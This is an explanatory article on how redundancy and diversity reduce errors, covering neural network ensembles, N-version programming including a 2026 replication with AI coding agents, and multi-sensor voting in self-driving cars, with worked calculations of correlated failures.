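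### Why separate starts give different networks

It takes less computation to train one network and make variants of it than to train several, for example by saving the network at several points during training or adding small random changes to its final weights. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) measured how much such variants differ in their predictions, using networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

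Variants of one network mostly gave the same answers, even when their weights were far apart. Networks trained from separate starts differed much more. On photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, the average divergence between the networks' predicted probabilities was 0.384 for separate starts, 0.153 for versions saved during one run, and 0.034 for one of the methods that add random changes to the final weights.

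Training error is like the height of a landscape in which each location is a setting of the weights. Training moves downhill, and different starts lead to different valleys. Earlier researchers had found winding paths of low error between these valleys. Fort and colleagues followed one and found that accuracy stayed nearly constant while the predictions changed. Many different networks therefore fit the data about equally well, and Dietterich expected combining classifiers to help in this situation.

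Separate starts do not make errors independent, however. If two networks each classified 90% of images correctly among ten classes, and their errors were independent, they would disagree on 18.9% of the images. Only one would be right on 18%, and both would be wrong in different ways on 0.9%. Fort and colleagues calculated the equivalent figure for their own networks, and even those trained from separate starts disagreed less than that.

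Most of the difference between networks arises early in training. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) trained small language models and split some runs into branches that saw the remaining data in different orders. Their fitted curve implies that branches that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of the benefit of averaging independently trained models, and that branches that separate with a tenth of the training left lose about 82%.

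### The Krogh–Vedelsby decomposition

For numerical predictions, a simple formula gives the exact benefit of averaging. Krogh and Vedelsby published it in 1994, and Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extended it to other measures of error. Let y be the true value, qᵢ the prediction of member i, and q̄ the average prediction. Each member's error has two parts:

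qᵢ − y = (qᵢ − q̄) + (q̄ − y)

Squaring both sides gives:

(qᵢ − y)² = (qᵢ − q̄)² + (q̄ − y)² + 2(qᵢ − q̄)(q̄ − y)

Now average over the members. The last term disappears, because deviations from an average always sum to zero. Rearranging what remains gives:

(q̄ − y)² = average of (qᵢ − y)² − average of (qᵢ − q̄)²

In words, the ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus their spread around the ensemble's prediction.

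Suppose a house is worth $300,000 and two networks predict $290,000 and $320,000. In thousands of dollars, their squared errors are 100 and 400, which average 250. The ensemble predicts the average of the two predictions, 305. Each network is 15 away from that, so the spread, measured as the average squared distance, is 225. The ensemble's squared error is 250 − 225 = 25, lower than either network's.

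If the first network had predicted $310,000 instead, its squared error would still be 100 and the members' average squared error would still be 250. But the ensemble would predict $315,000, and the spread would be only 25. The ensemble's squared error would then be 225, which is lower than the members' average but higher than the first network's. Because the spread is never negative, the ensemble's squared error is never higher than the members' average, but it can be higher than the best member's.

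The formula also shows how the benefit grows with the number of members M. If all members have the same expected prediction, variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, the expected spread is:

σ²(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/M)

Two members give half of the largest possible benefit, five give 80% and ten give 90%. The ImageNet log loss follows this pattern closely, although the formula is for squared error. Two networks gave 54% of the improvement from ten, and five gave 88%, compared with the predicted 56% and 89%.

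Wood and colleagues proved that a similar formula holds exactly for log loss if the ensemble takes the geometric mean of its members' probabilities and rescales the results to sum to 1. With ordinary averaging, the ensemble's log loss is still never higher than its members' average, but the size of the gain depends on which class is correct.

They also showed why greater spread does not always mean a better ensemble. On handwritten digits, ensembles of networks with 20 hidden units had more spread than ensembles of networks with 100, but the larger networks made better ensembles because each network was much more accurate.

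### Why voting has no such guarantee

Suppose two classifiers answer A and a third answers B. If A is correct, their average error is one third and the vote is right, so voting helps. If B is correct, their average error is two thirds and the vote is wrong, so voting hurts. The classifiers disagree by the same amount in both cases. With squared error, by contrast, a given spread in the predictions lowers the ensemble's error below the members' average error by the same amount whatever the true value is.

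Wood and colleagues proved that when each answer counts simply as right or wrong, no way of combining the members makes the gain depend only on their outputs. This result covers averaging probabilities, so the guarantee for a deep ensemble's log loss does not extend to its error rate.

A vote can have up to twice the error rate of its average member, because the vote is wrong on an input only if at least half of the members are wrong on it. The worst case occurs when members make mistakes only on inputs where a bare majority of them is wrong. For example, if slightly more than half of the members are wrong on the same 20% of inputs and no member is wrong on the rest, the average member errs on just over 10% of inputs and the vote errs on 20%.

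Researchers have nevertheless proposed dozens of ways to measure diversity in the hope of predicting how well an ensemble will vote. Kuncheva and Whitaker compared many of them in 2003. Some score how much two classifiers differ and average this over all pairs, while others consider all the members at once. Wood and colleagues report that no measure in that comparison tracked the ensemble's performance better than the others. The example of A and B suggests one reason, which is that a measure based only on the classifiers' answers has the same value whether voting helps or hurts.

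### How much disagreement is enough

A more useful approach is to compare the members' disagreement with their error rate. In *When are ensembles really effective?* (2023), Theisen, Kim and colleagues divide the share of inputs on which two randomly chosen members disagree by the average error rate. Call this ratio D. With two classes, they proved that:

D − 1 ≤ share of errors that voting removes ≤ D

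With K classes, the lower limit becomes [2(K − 1)D − (3K − 4)]/K, and the upper limit stays the same.

Suppose the members of a large two-class ensemble err on 10% of inputs. If two of them typically disagree on 4% of inputs, then D = 0.4. Voting removes at most 40% of the errors, so the vote errs on at least 6% of inputs. If they disagree on 16%, then D = 1.6, and the vote errs on at most 4%. A 4% disagreement would help much more if the members erred on only 2% of inputs.

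The result requires a condition that Theisen and colleagues call competence, which rules out the worst case, in which a narrow majority of the members is wrong on many inputs. Roughly, inputs on which a minority of the members are wrong must be at least as common as inputs on which a similarly sized minority are right. Competence also guarantees that the vote is no worse than the average member. The condition held on all the tasks they tested, including image recognition, text classification and tabular data.

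"When Are Ensembles Really Effective?" (Theisen et al., 2023) reports that D, the ratio of the networks' disagreement rate to their average error rate, often drops below 1 when networks become large enough to fit every training example perfectly, and that voting then helps less. Tree ensembles kept benefiting from voting even when they fit the training data perfectly. This may be part of the reason that ensembles became standard for trees while most people who use neural networks train only one.

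### Training networks to disagree

Spread among the members' predictions lowers the ensemble's error, but training for it directly also changes the members' own errors. Two classifiers that give different answers cannot both be right, so networks that are already accurate can disagree more only by making more mistakes.

*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) examined nearly 600 ensembles and found that encouraging diversity could help small networks but often made ensembles of large ones worse. Discouraging diversity in large networks often did no harm. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found a similar result with language models. Penalizing agreement during training increased the spread at every model size, but it also made the individual models worse, which cancelled most of the benefit.

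Networks trained separately usually make a better ensemble than networks trained together to minimize the error of their average, even though the average is what users will see. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) traces this to a flaw in the joint training objective, which allows networks to appear diverse without learning anything different.

In the house example, suppose that both networks predict $315,000. Adding $50,000 to one prediction and subtracting it from the other leaves the average unchanged. The spread rises from 0 to 2,500, and the members' average squared error rises by the same amount, from 225 to 2,725. A diversity measure would show a large increase, but the ensemble has gained no information. In the paper's experiments, this kind of artificial diversity severely damaged performance on new data.

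### One larger network

A developer with enough compute to train four networks could instead train a single larger one. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one WideResNet-18-4, a wider network of a related design. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10. This score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. On a newer set of photographs collected in the same way, both scored 0.210.

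The two approaches also helped with the same photographs. For each photograph, Abe and colleagues measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The correlation between the two improvements was 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the newer one, about as high as it would be between two equally good ensembles. The ensemble therefore did not seem to be correcting a kind of error that a larger network would miss.

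Abe and colleagues found that ensemble members disagree more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, but each member is also less certain on the unfamiliar images. When they compared images with the same level of individual uncertainty, the extra disagreement almost vanished. This weakened the case for a further advantage that many researchers had believed ensembles had, that disagreement among members would signal uncertainty on unfamiliar data. Among single networks, the error rate on familiar images closely predicted the error rate on unfamiliar ones, and the same relationship held for ensembles. Mixing networks of different designs did not change this.

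Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved a version of this result for random feature models, which are simplified networks that compute many random features of the input and learn only how to weight them. When each model has more features than it needs to fit the training data exactly, an average of infinitely many models makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. This equivalence is exact without regularization (a penalty on large weights) and approximate when the penalty is small. Finite ensembles quickly approach a single model with the same total number of parameters. When the models are too small to fit the data exactly, averaging has a benefit of its own because it acts as regularization.

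Real networks also learn their features, so the theorem does not settle the question for them. Abe and colleagues chose single networks that matched ensembles in accuracy, so their experiments show that a single network can equal an ensemble, but not which of the two requires fewer resources. They still recommended ensembles as a reliable way to improve a network, since finding an equally good single network can take some work.

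### Comparisons at equal cost

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared ensembles of two or three language models with single models. In one set of comparisons, the single model had as many parameters as the whole ensemble and trained on the same data. In another, it used the same total training computation. The single model had a lower log loss in most comparisons, but the gap generally shrank as the models grew.

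An ensemble outperforms one larger model when the ensemble's spread is greater than the improvement from the larger model. Both quantities shrink with scale, but the spread shrinks more slowly. In the Pythia family of language models, the fitted trends imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces the spread by about 27% and the avoidable part of the log loss by about 36%. If these trends continue, ensembles with any fixed number of members will eventually outperform the larger model as scale increases. Some ensembles already did so on specialized text, such as chess games and chemical formulas, where the models disagreed more.

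The case for ensembles is stronger when training data are scarce. A developer with more computing power than data has to train on the same text repeatedly, and a larger network then overfits sooner, learning accidental details of the text. Adding another network does not have this effect. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimated the lowest log loss that each approach could reach on a fixed data set with unlimited computation. The estimated limit was 3.43 for a single model as its size grows, and 3.34 for an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models as their number grows. An ensemble of three such models did better than the single model's estimated limit.

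Whether an ensemble beats a single model depends on how large the single model may be. In the simplified models of *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), widening one model worked better on small budgets, and ensembles worked better on larger ones if no model could be wider than 256 units. A single model that could be up to 16 times wider than that beat ensembles of up to 32 of the 256-unit models.

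Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, turned the choice into a rule of thumb. They trained language models of various sizes, for various numbers of passes through the data, and fitted a formula for the log loss that includes the number of ensemble members. For U tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of a word), two or more models beat one when the budget exceeds about:

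14,000 × U^1.9 arithmetic operations

With 100 million tokens of text, a second model becomes worth training at about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, enough to train a model with 400 million parameters on the whole text about 90 times. At 10²⁰ operations, the rule gives about three models. In tests at that budget, the full method reached a log loss below 3.20, while an earlier single-model method never got below 3.35 at any budget. Part of this improvement came from better training settings. With ten times as much text, the threshold for a second model is about eighty times higher.

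## Programs written several times from one specification

Neural networks trained from different starting points make partly different mistakes, but copies of an ordinary program all produce the same output for the same input, right or wrong. N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978, introduces variety by having several teams separately write a program from the same specification, the document that states what the program has to do. A computer runs all N versions on every input, and a voter passes on the answer that most of them give.

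Engineers soon applied the idea to safety-critical systems, using two versions of a program. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing's slats and flaps. If the programs' outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. Swedish State Railways ran two signaling programs around Gothenburg and turned the lights red when the outputs differed.

Some proponents argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, because voting would make up the difference. One suggestion was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists. The argument depends on the versions failing independently. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

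### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of whether programs written separately from one specification fail independently. In the experiment, 27 students each wrote a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The program takes up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and combines the results into a decision. Each run produces 241 yes-or-no outputs, and a single wrong output counted as a failure.

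Nine of the students were at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. They all worked in Pascal from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million cases.

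The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Separating the students geographically did not prevent their programs from failing on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 2,297 inputs and one Irvine program on 936. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on about two of the same inputs, but they failed together on 325.

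Some of the coincident failures came from shared misunderstandings. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons agree in exact arithmetic, but the program compared numbers with limited precision, so borderline cases came out differently. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by looking at the angle they form, and forgot that both 0 and 180 degrees count. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first failed whenever the second did. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson did not think that ambiguities in the specification had caused the shared faults.

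Voting still removed most of the failures. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) report in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* that a single program in this experiment failed on an average of 698 inputs per million, while a majority vote of three programs failed on an average of 37, which is 95% fewer. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 1.1 inputs per million. (The 126 expected coincidences are spread over 351 possible pairs of programs, and each group of three contains three pairs.) Anyone who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the remaining failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

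### The dispute over the result

Avizienis and several of his former students objected that the experiment had not tested real N-version programming. They called the programming process casual, the acceptance test too short and the task too small, with a specification of only six pages. In their own later experiment at UCLA, six teams worked from a 64-page specification and followed strict rules on communication. Testing before acceptance found 82 faults, including only one identical pair.

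In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not measure independence. A voter compares outputs, and versions can fail on the same input because of faults that look unrelated in the code. The UCLA papers gave no failure rates and no test of independence. Knight and Leveson also argued that the long specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the teams less room to differ.

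Knight and Leveson's strongest evidence was an experiment led by NASA, in which four universities produced 20 programs by a method close to UCLA's. Its results also contradicted the assumption that the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence failed for the program they studied, and the NASA experiment made it hard to attribute their result to their students or procedure. Neither experiment compared N-version programming with spending the same money on testing.

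### Why separate work does not produce independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that programs can fail together even if the teams writing them work in complete isolation, because some inputs are harder than others. Let the difficulty of input x, θ(x), be the share that would fail on x among all programs that teams might write for the specification.

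Now pick two programs at random. On a particular input x, each fails with probability θ(x). Because the teams worked separately, the probability that both fail on x is θ(x)². In use, however, the inputs vary, so this has to be averaged over them. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, which gives:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be E[θ]². The actual probability is E[θ]² plus the variance of θ, which is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally difficult. In almost any real task, separately written programs will therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

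Suppose every program handles the same 99% of inputs correctly, and each has a 10% chance of failing on any input in the other 1%. A single program then fails on 0.1% of inputs, or 1,000 per million. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input per million. They actually fail together on 0.01 × 0.1² of inputs, or 100 per million. When one program fails, the input must be from the difficult 1%, so the chance that the other also fails rises from 0.1% to 10%.

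The same formula gives the error correlation between two randomly chosen programs as ρ = Var(θ) / (E[θ](1 − E[θ])), which is only about 0.1 in this example. When failures are rare, even a weak correlation can multiply the number of coincident failures by a hundred.

A majority vote of three programs fails on an input of difficulty θ with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. In the example, the vote fails on 280 inputs per million, compared with 1,000 for a single program and three for a vote of programs that fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee considered a similar case, in which an average program failed on 0.02% of inputs and 10% of programs failed on the hardest inputs. They needed 17 versions to get the failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if the programs failed independently. But adding versions makes the vote more likely to fail on any input that most programs would get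 wrong.

### Making different inputs hard

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that all the teams work in the same way, so that they all find the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the teams have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or design rules. Methods A and B then have their own difficulty functions, and the chance that a program from each fails on the same input is:

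P(both fail) = E[θA θB] = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. If they tend to be easy for the other, it is negative, and the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. For example, if method A has trouble only with the geometry and method B only with the arithmetic, the programs never fail together.

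The probability that the programs in a mixed pair fail together is at most the average of the probabilities for an A pair and a B pair. This is because (θA − θB)² cannot be negative, so E[θA θB] is at most the average of E[θA²] and E[θB²]. A mixed pair can still be more likely to fail together than a pair from the better method alone.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites the Airbus A320's flight control software as an example of such forced diversity. Boeing decided against multiple software versions for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which Boeing relied on to catch mistakes in the requirements.

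The theory does not predict which methods produce programs that tend to fail on different inputs. To find out, someone has to write many programs by each method and see where they fail. This was too expensive to do often with human programmers, but AI coding agents have made it cheap.

### The experiment repeated with AI agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). A coding agent is a language model combined with software, called a harness, that lets it edit files and run programs. They used 23 models in five harnesses (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and had each model write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, for 69 attempts. Forty-eight programs passed 200 random tests. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 did not deliver the required program, five crashed immediately and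 four gave wrong answers.

On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, and the worst failed on 10,469. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

Nearly all of the coincidences came from one mistake in geometry. Three of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. For two of them, many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, called the circumcircle, and checked whether it was small enough. This works if the triangle has no angle above 90 degrees. Otherwise a smaller circle, with the longest side as its diameter, also contains the points. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) are almost in line. They fit in a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13, so a program with this mistake would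 wrongly report that they do not fit in a circle of radius 10.

Ron and colleagues attribute many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle condition seems hard rather than ambiguous, since it has only one correct reading. An ambiguity did affect some programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those programs compared angles in a way that was correct in exact arithmetic but not under the specification's rule for comparing numbers with limited precision, a mistake similar to the students' mistake with cosines.

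Changing the language or the agent did little to prevent shared failures. The circle mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs by several agents. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 65% of same-agent pairs and 55% of different-agent pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Codex was the exception, since none of its 11 accepted programs failed.

The researchers then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took majority votes. The table compares the results with those from 1986.

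| Failures per million inputs | 27 student programs | 48 AI-written programs |
|---|---|---|
| Average single program | 698 | 387 |
| Average majority of three | 37 | 131 |
| Majority of three, if failures were independent | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Best single program | 0 | 0 |

The independence prediction for the AI-written programs comes from the 115 expected coincidences, spread over 1,128 pairs. If every program had the average failure rate, p = 0.000387, the prediction would be 3p², or 0.45 per million. The actual failure rate for votes of three was several hundred times higher than either prediction.

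Voting cut the failure rate by about two-thirds, but about four-fifths of that improvement came from outvoting a single bad program. The published counts imply that 18 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Sixteen of them failed on nothing else, while the worst program also failed on about 10,000 other inputs, where any two partners could outvote it. Programs averaged 387 failures each, and the worst program's extra failures contributed 209 of that average.

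Voting did little to reduce failures from the circle mistake, which averaged 157 per million in single programs and 131 in votes of three. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts 133 for votes of three, because θ is 18/48 = 0.375 on the 419 inputs and a vote of three fails on each with probability 3θ² − 2θ³ = 0.316. Groups of five would have averaged about 111.

The ratio of observed to expected coincidences is a poor predictor of how well voting works. It was about 10 for the students and 3.7 for the AI agents, but voting removed 95% of the students' failures and 66% of the agents'. An input counts once in the ratio whether two programs fail on it or 18 do. In the 1986 experiment, 71% of the coincidences involved only two or three of the 27 programs.

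This is still one small program, and each combination of agent, model and language wrote it only once. A second run could produce more or fewer programs with the circle mistake, which would change the result of voting.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used many more tasks: 224 problems from programming contests. They had twelve language models attempt each problem in five programming languages, using three kinds of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem. A program or a vote counted as correct only if it passed all of these tests.

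The average program was wrong 12% of the time, a vote of three programs 10% and a vote of five 9%. Nogueira and colleagues found that votes of three achieved 43% of the reduction in error that would be expected if the programs failed independently, and votes of five achieved 44%. Going by the rounded figures, a vote of three would have been wrong roughly 7% of the time if failures had been independent.

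The independence prediction assumes that a program is equally likely to fail any of the tests for a problem. The shortfall therefore includes the effect of differences in test difficulty, as well as mistakes that models share for other reasons. Failures coincided more on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, than on ordinary tests.

Using different models helped most. Three programs written by the same model achieved 0.27 of the possible gain, compared with 0.44 for three written by at least two models. Mixing languages raised the share from 0.37 to 0.44, and mixing prompts raised it from 0.41 to 0.44. The best pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five.

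Even so, no combination of models beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone was right 98% of the time, and the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, was right 97% of the time. The other models did better combined with GPT-OSS than alone.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. For one problem about how values connect on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most had the same underlying flaw of using totals, such as the grid's dimensions, instead of the arrangement of the values. Different failure patterns can still help a vote, because only a majority of the programs must be right on each test, but they do not show that the models approached the problem in different ways.

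These numbers may not hold for other problems and models, because Nogueira and colleagues left out problems that were very easy or very hard for an earlier set of models and did not test the largest models available. In the study, the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models, but programs written by the same strong model still tended to fail together.

### When three versions are worth more than one good one

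The software engineer Les Hatton argued in 1997 that N-version programming is worthwhile even if the versions do not fail independently. He claimed that three ordinary versions with a vote would usually be more reliable than one excellent program built with the same money, because voting lowers the failure rate by more than the best known methods for improving a single program. He also expected the advantage to grow as the required reliability rises.

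Littlewood and colleagues disputed this last step. They reanalyzed the 1986 data, removing the worst programs to imitate a better development process. As they did, the advantage of voting grew unevenly, from a factor of 19 with all the programs to more than 40 in several later comparisons. This fits Hatton's expectation, but NASA's data do not. Under one set of conditions, single programs failed on about 6,400 inputs per million and votes of three programs on 100, a factor of 64. Under the conditions in which single programs were most reliable, they failed on 38 inputs per million and votes of three on 18, a factor of about two.

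Three versions are worth paying for if voting lowers the failure rate more than spending the same money on one version would. Voting reduced failures by a factor of three for the AI-written launch programs, but more testing could probably have reduced them further. The circle mistake affects 419 inputs per million, so the 200 acceptance tests had only an 8% chance of exposing a program that contained it. With 10,000 random tests, the chance would have been over 98%, and an agent could then have repaired the program. A repaired program would fail less often than the average vote of three, without needing two others to run beside it.

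That calculation assumes a trusted reference program to check the answers, which Ron and colleagues had and most developers do not. Without one, a developer can run extra versions during testing and look for inputs on which they disagree. Of the possible pairs of the 48 programs, some included at least one program with the circle mistake. In 78% of those pairs, the other program was free of it, so comparing the two would have revealed the problem. In the rest, both programs would have agreed on the wrong answer. AI agents lower the cost of writing extra versions, but someone still has to decide which program is right when they disagree.

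Testing with hand-picked cases is less likely to expose a shared mistake, because the people who write the tests may share it. Knight and Leveson cite a 1988 comparison by Shimeall and Leveson, using eight versions of a program, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. Testing can also reduce the benefit of voting, because debugging may leave the versions more alike even as it makes each one more reliable. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models this trade-off.

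Testing also brings diminishing returns, since it tends to find the faults that cause the most failures first. In IBM data that Littlewood and colleagues cite, about a third of the faults found were so rare that each would cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of use. The case for redundancy is stronger when the remaining faults are this rare and differ between versions, or when a disagreement between versions can trigger a safe response, as with the railway signals that turn red. Two programs are enough for such a response, and the arrangement fails only if both make the same mistake.

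For the most critical systems, neither testing nor voting can provide the required proof. To be 99% confident that a program fails on at most one demand in 10,000, engineers must see it handle about 46,000 demands without failing. Critical aircraft software is usually required to fail at most once in a billion hours. Developers cannot establish that figure by multiplying the failure rates of separate versions, because the calculation assumes that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify this assumption at such low failure rates.

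## Self-driving cars with separate camera, radar and lidar channels

Many self-driving cars carry several kinds of sensor. Cameras capture color and fine detail, radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar measures distance by timing pulses of laser light. Perception software turns these measurements into a list of nearby vehicles, pedestrians and other obstacles. Designers can merge the data early and pass it to a single neural network, or build separate channels that each detect obstacles on their own.

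Each channel should detect some of what the others miss. Some developers also use separate channels because, as with critical aircraft software, nobody can run the whole system long enough to measure a very low failure rate. If the channels fail independently, engineers can test each one to a much weaker standard and multiply their failure probabilities.

### Mobileye's claim

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, divides perception into a camera subsystem and a radar-lidar subsystem. It describes the chance that both subsystems miss a critical object as the product of their individual chances of missing it. If each subsystem missed one object in 10,000, both would miss one in 100 million.

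In many cars, each sensor supplies part of a single picture of the road. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes a stricter arrangement, in which each subsystem must detect everything and build its own full picture. Mobileye built one development car that drives using only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar.

Mobileye estimates that if the sensor data were merged early, validating each software update would take hundreds of millions of hours of driving data. With separate subsystems, it expects to need only tens of thousands of hours, roughly the square root of that number. Showing a failure rate of one per 400 million hours takes at least 400 million hours of data, but two independent subsystems would together reach that rate if each failed once in 20,000 hours.

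Even if the subsystems fail independently, the product rule applies only to missed objects, and only if the car responds to any object that either subsystem reports. False alarms from the two subsystems then add up, as they did with the smoke detectors.

Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, says another advantage is that the car can keep driving safely when one subsystem fails. If a camera stops working and the car detects the fault, it only needs the radar-lidar subsystem to work for the rest of the trip, so this advantage does not depend on multiplying tiny probabilities.

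### A bound that allows some dependence

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, gave a more careful version of the argument, with three subsystems and a majority vote. They aimed for at most one dangerous perception mistake per billion hours. Checking this directly would require recording 3.3 million cars for a year.

The researchers counted two kinds of mistake separately. A miss is a dangerous situation that the system classifies as safe. A ghost is a safe situation that it classifies as dangerous, which can make the car brake hard in front of another vehicle.

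Their definition of approximate independence limits how often two subsystems make the same kind of mistake together:

P(both err) ≤ c × P(first errs) × P(second errs)

Independent errors satisfy this with c = 1. The condition is one-sided, because errors that coincide less often than chance do no harm.

Suppose each subsystem misses with probability at most p. The vote misses only if at least two subsystems do. Each of the three pairs misses together with probability at most cp², so the vote misses with probability at most 3cp². The same bound holds for ghosts, so the two error probabilities sum to at most 6cp².

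With c = 1, the target of 10⁻⁹ allows each subsystem one miss and one ghost in about 77,000 hours. This is why Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that on the order of 10⁵ hours of data would be enough, instead of 10⁹. The requirement grows with the square root of c, so c = 100 would raise it to about 770,000 hours. If the subsystems always erred together, c would be 1/p and the vote would not reduce the amount of testing needed.

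Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue from physics that c is small. Radar works well in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have trouble in bad weather but not with metal. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but a camera may miss an object, while a lidar may report a ghost because its light bounces off particles in the air. Since the analysis counts misses and ghosts separately, these do not count as coinciding errors. They add that in heavy fog the affected subsystems would make the car drive slowly, so a needless emergency stop would do less damage.

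These are good reasons to expect a lower c than three cameras would have, but they do not establish its value. The same objects can also be hard to detect with different sensors. A small or partly hidden pedestrian gives every sensor less signal, just as some inputs in Knight and Leveson's experiment caused failures in programs that students had written separately.

### BMW's two-of-three vote

BMW used separate channels in its Personal Pilot L3, a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains the safety analysis behind it, using simplified examples with illustrative numbers. Camera, radar and lidar channels each track objects and check whether the car still has a safe distance to stop. The car brakes if at least two channels request emergency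 braking, so a single faulty channel cannot block a necessary stop or cause a needless one.

In their first example, the three sensors face 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians and miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. A sensor with no observed misses may still fail later, so the example estimates each failure probability as (misses + 1)/(encounters + 2). This gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is:

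p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

(The last term corrects for triple failures, which the first three terms count three times.) Testing the whole system would need about 100,000 failure-free encounters to support the same estimate, so assuming independence cuts the data needed by a factor of about 100.

Suppose that one pedestrian encounter in 10,000 involves something that makes at least two of the sensors fail together. This adds 10⁻⁴ to the failure probability, raising it to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, about ten times the prediction. The tests would probably not reveal the problem, because a sample of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of containing no such case, and the shared cause would raise each sensor's miss rate by only one in 10,000.

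In a second example, a vehicle partly blocks the lane, and the system may fail in at most one such encounter in two million. Werling and colleagues calculate that testing this directly would take about two million successful trials, which is not feasible even on a test track. Three independent channels would meet the target if each failed about once in 2,450 encounters. But if the failures of each pair had a correlation of only 0.01, the vote would fail roughly 8 to 25 times as often as the target allows, depending on how often all three channels failed at once.

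### Small correlations and rare failures

A correlation of 0.01 is close to zero by most standards. Its effect depends on how rare the failures are. If two channels each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, then:

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the value predicted under independence. As p falls, it shrinks in proportion to p², but the second term shrinks only in proportion to p and soon dominates.

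| Each channel fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, if ρ = 0.01 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 92 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 11 in a million | 11 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 million | about 1,000 |

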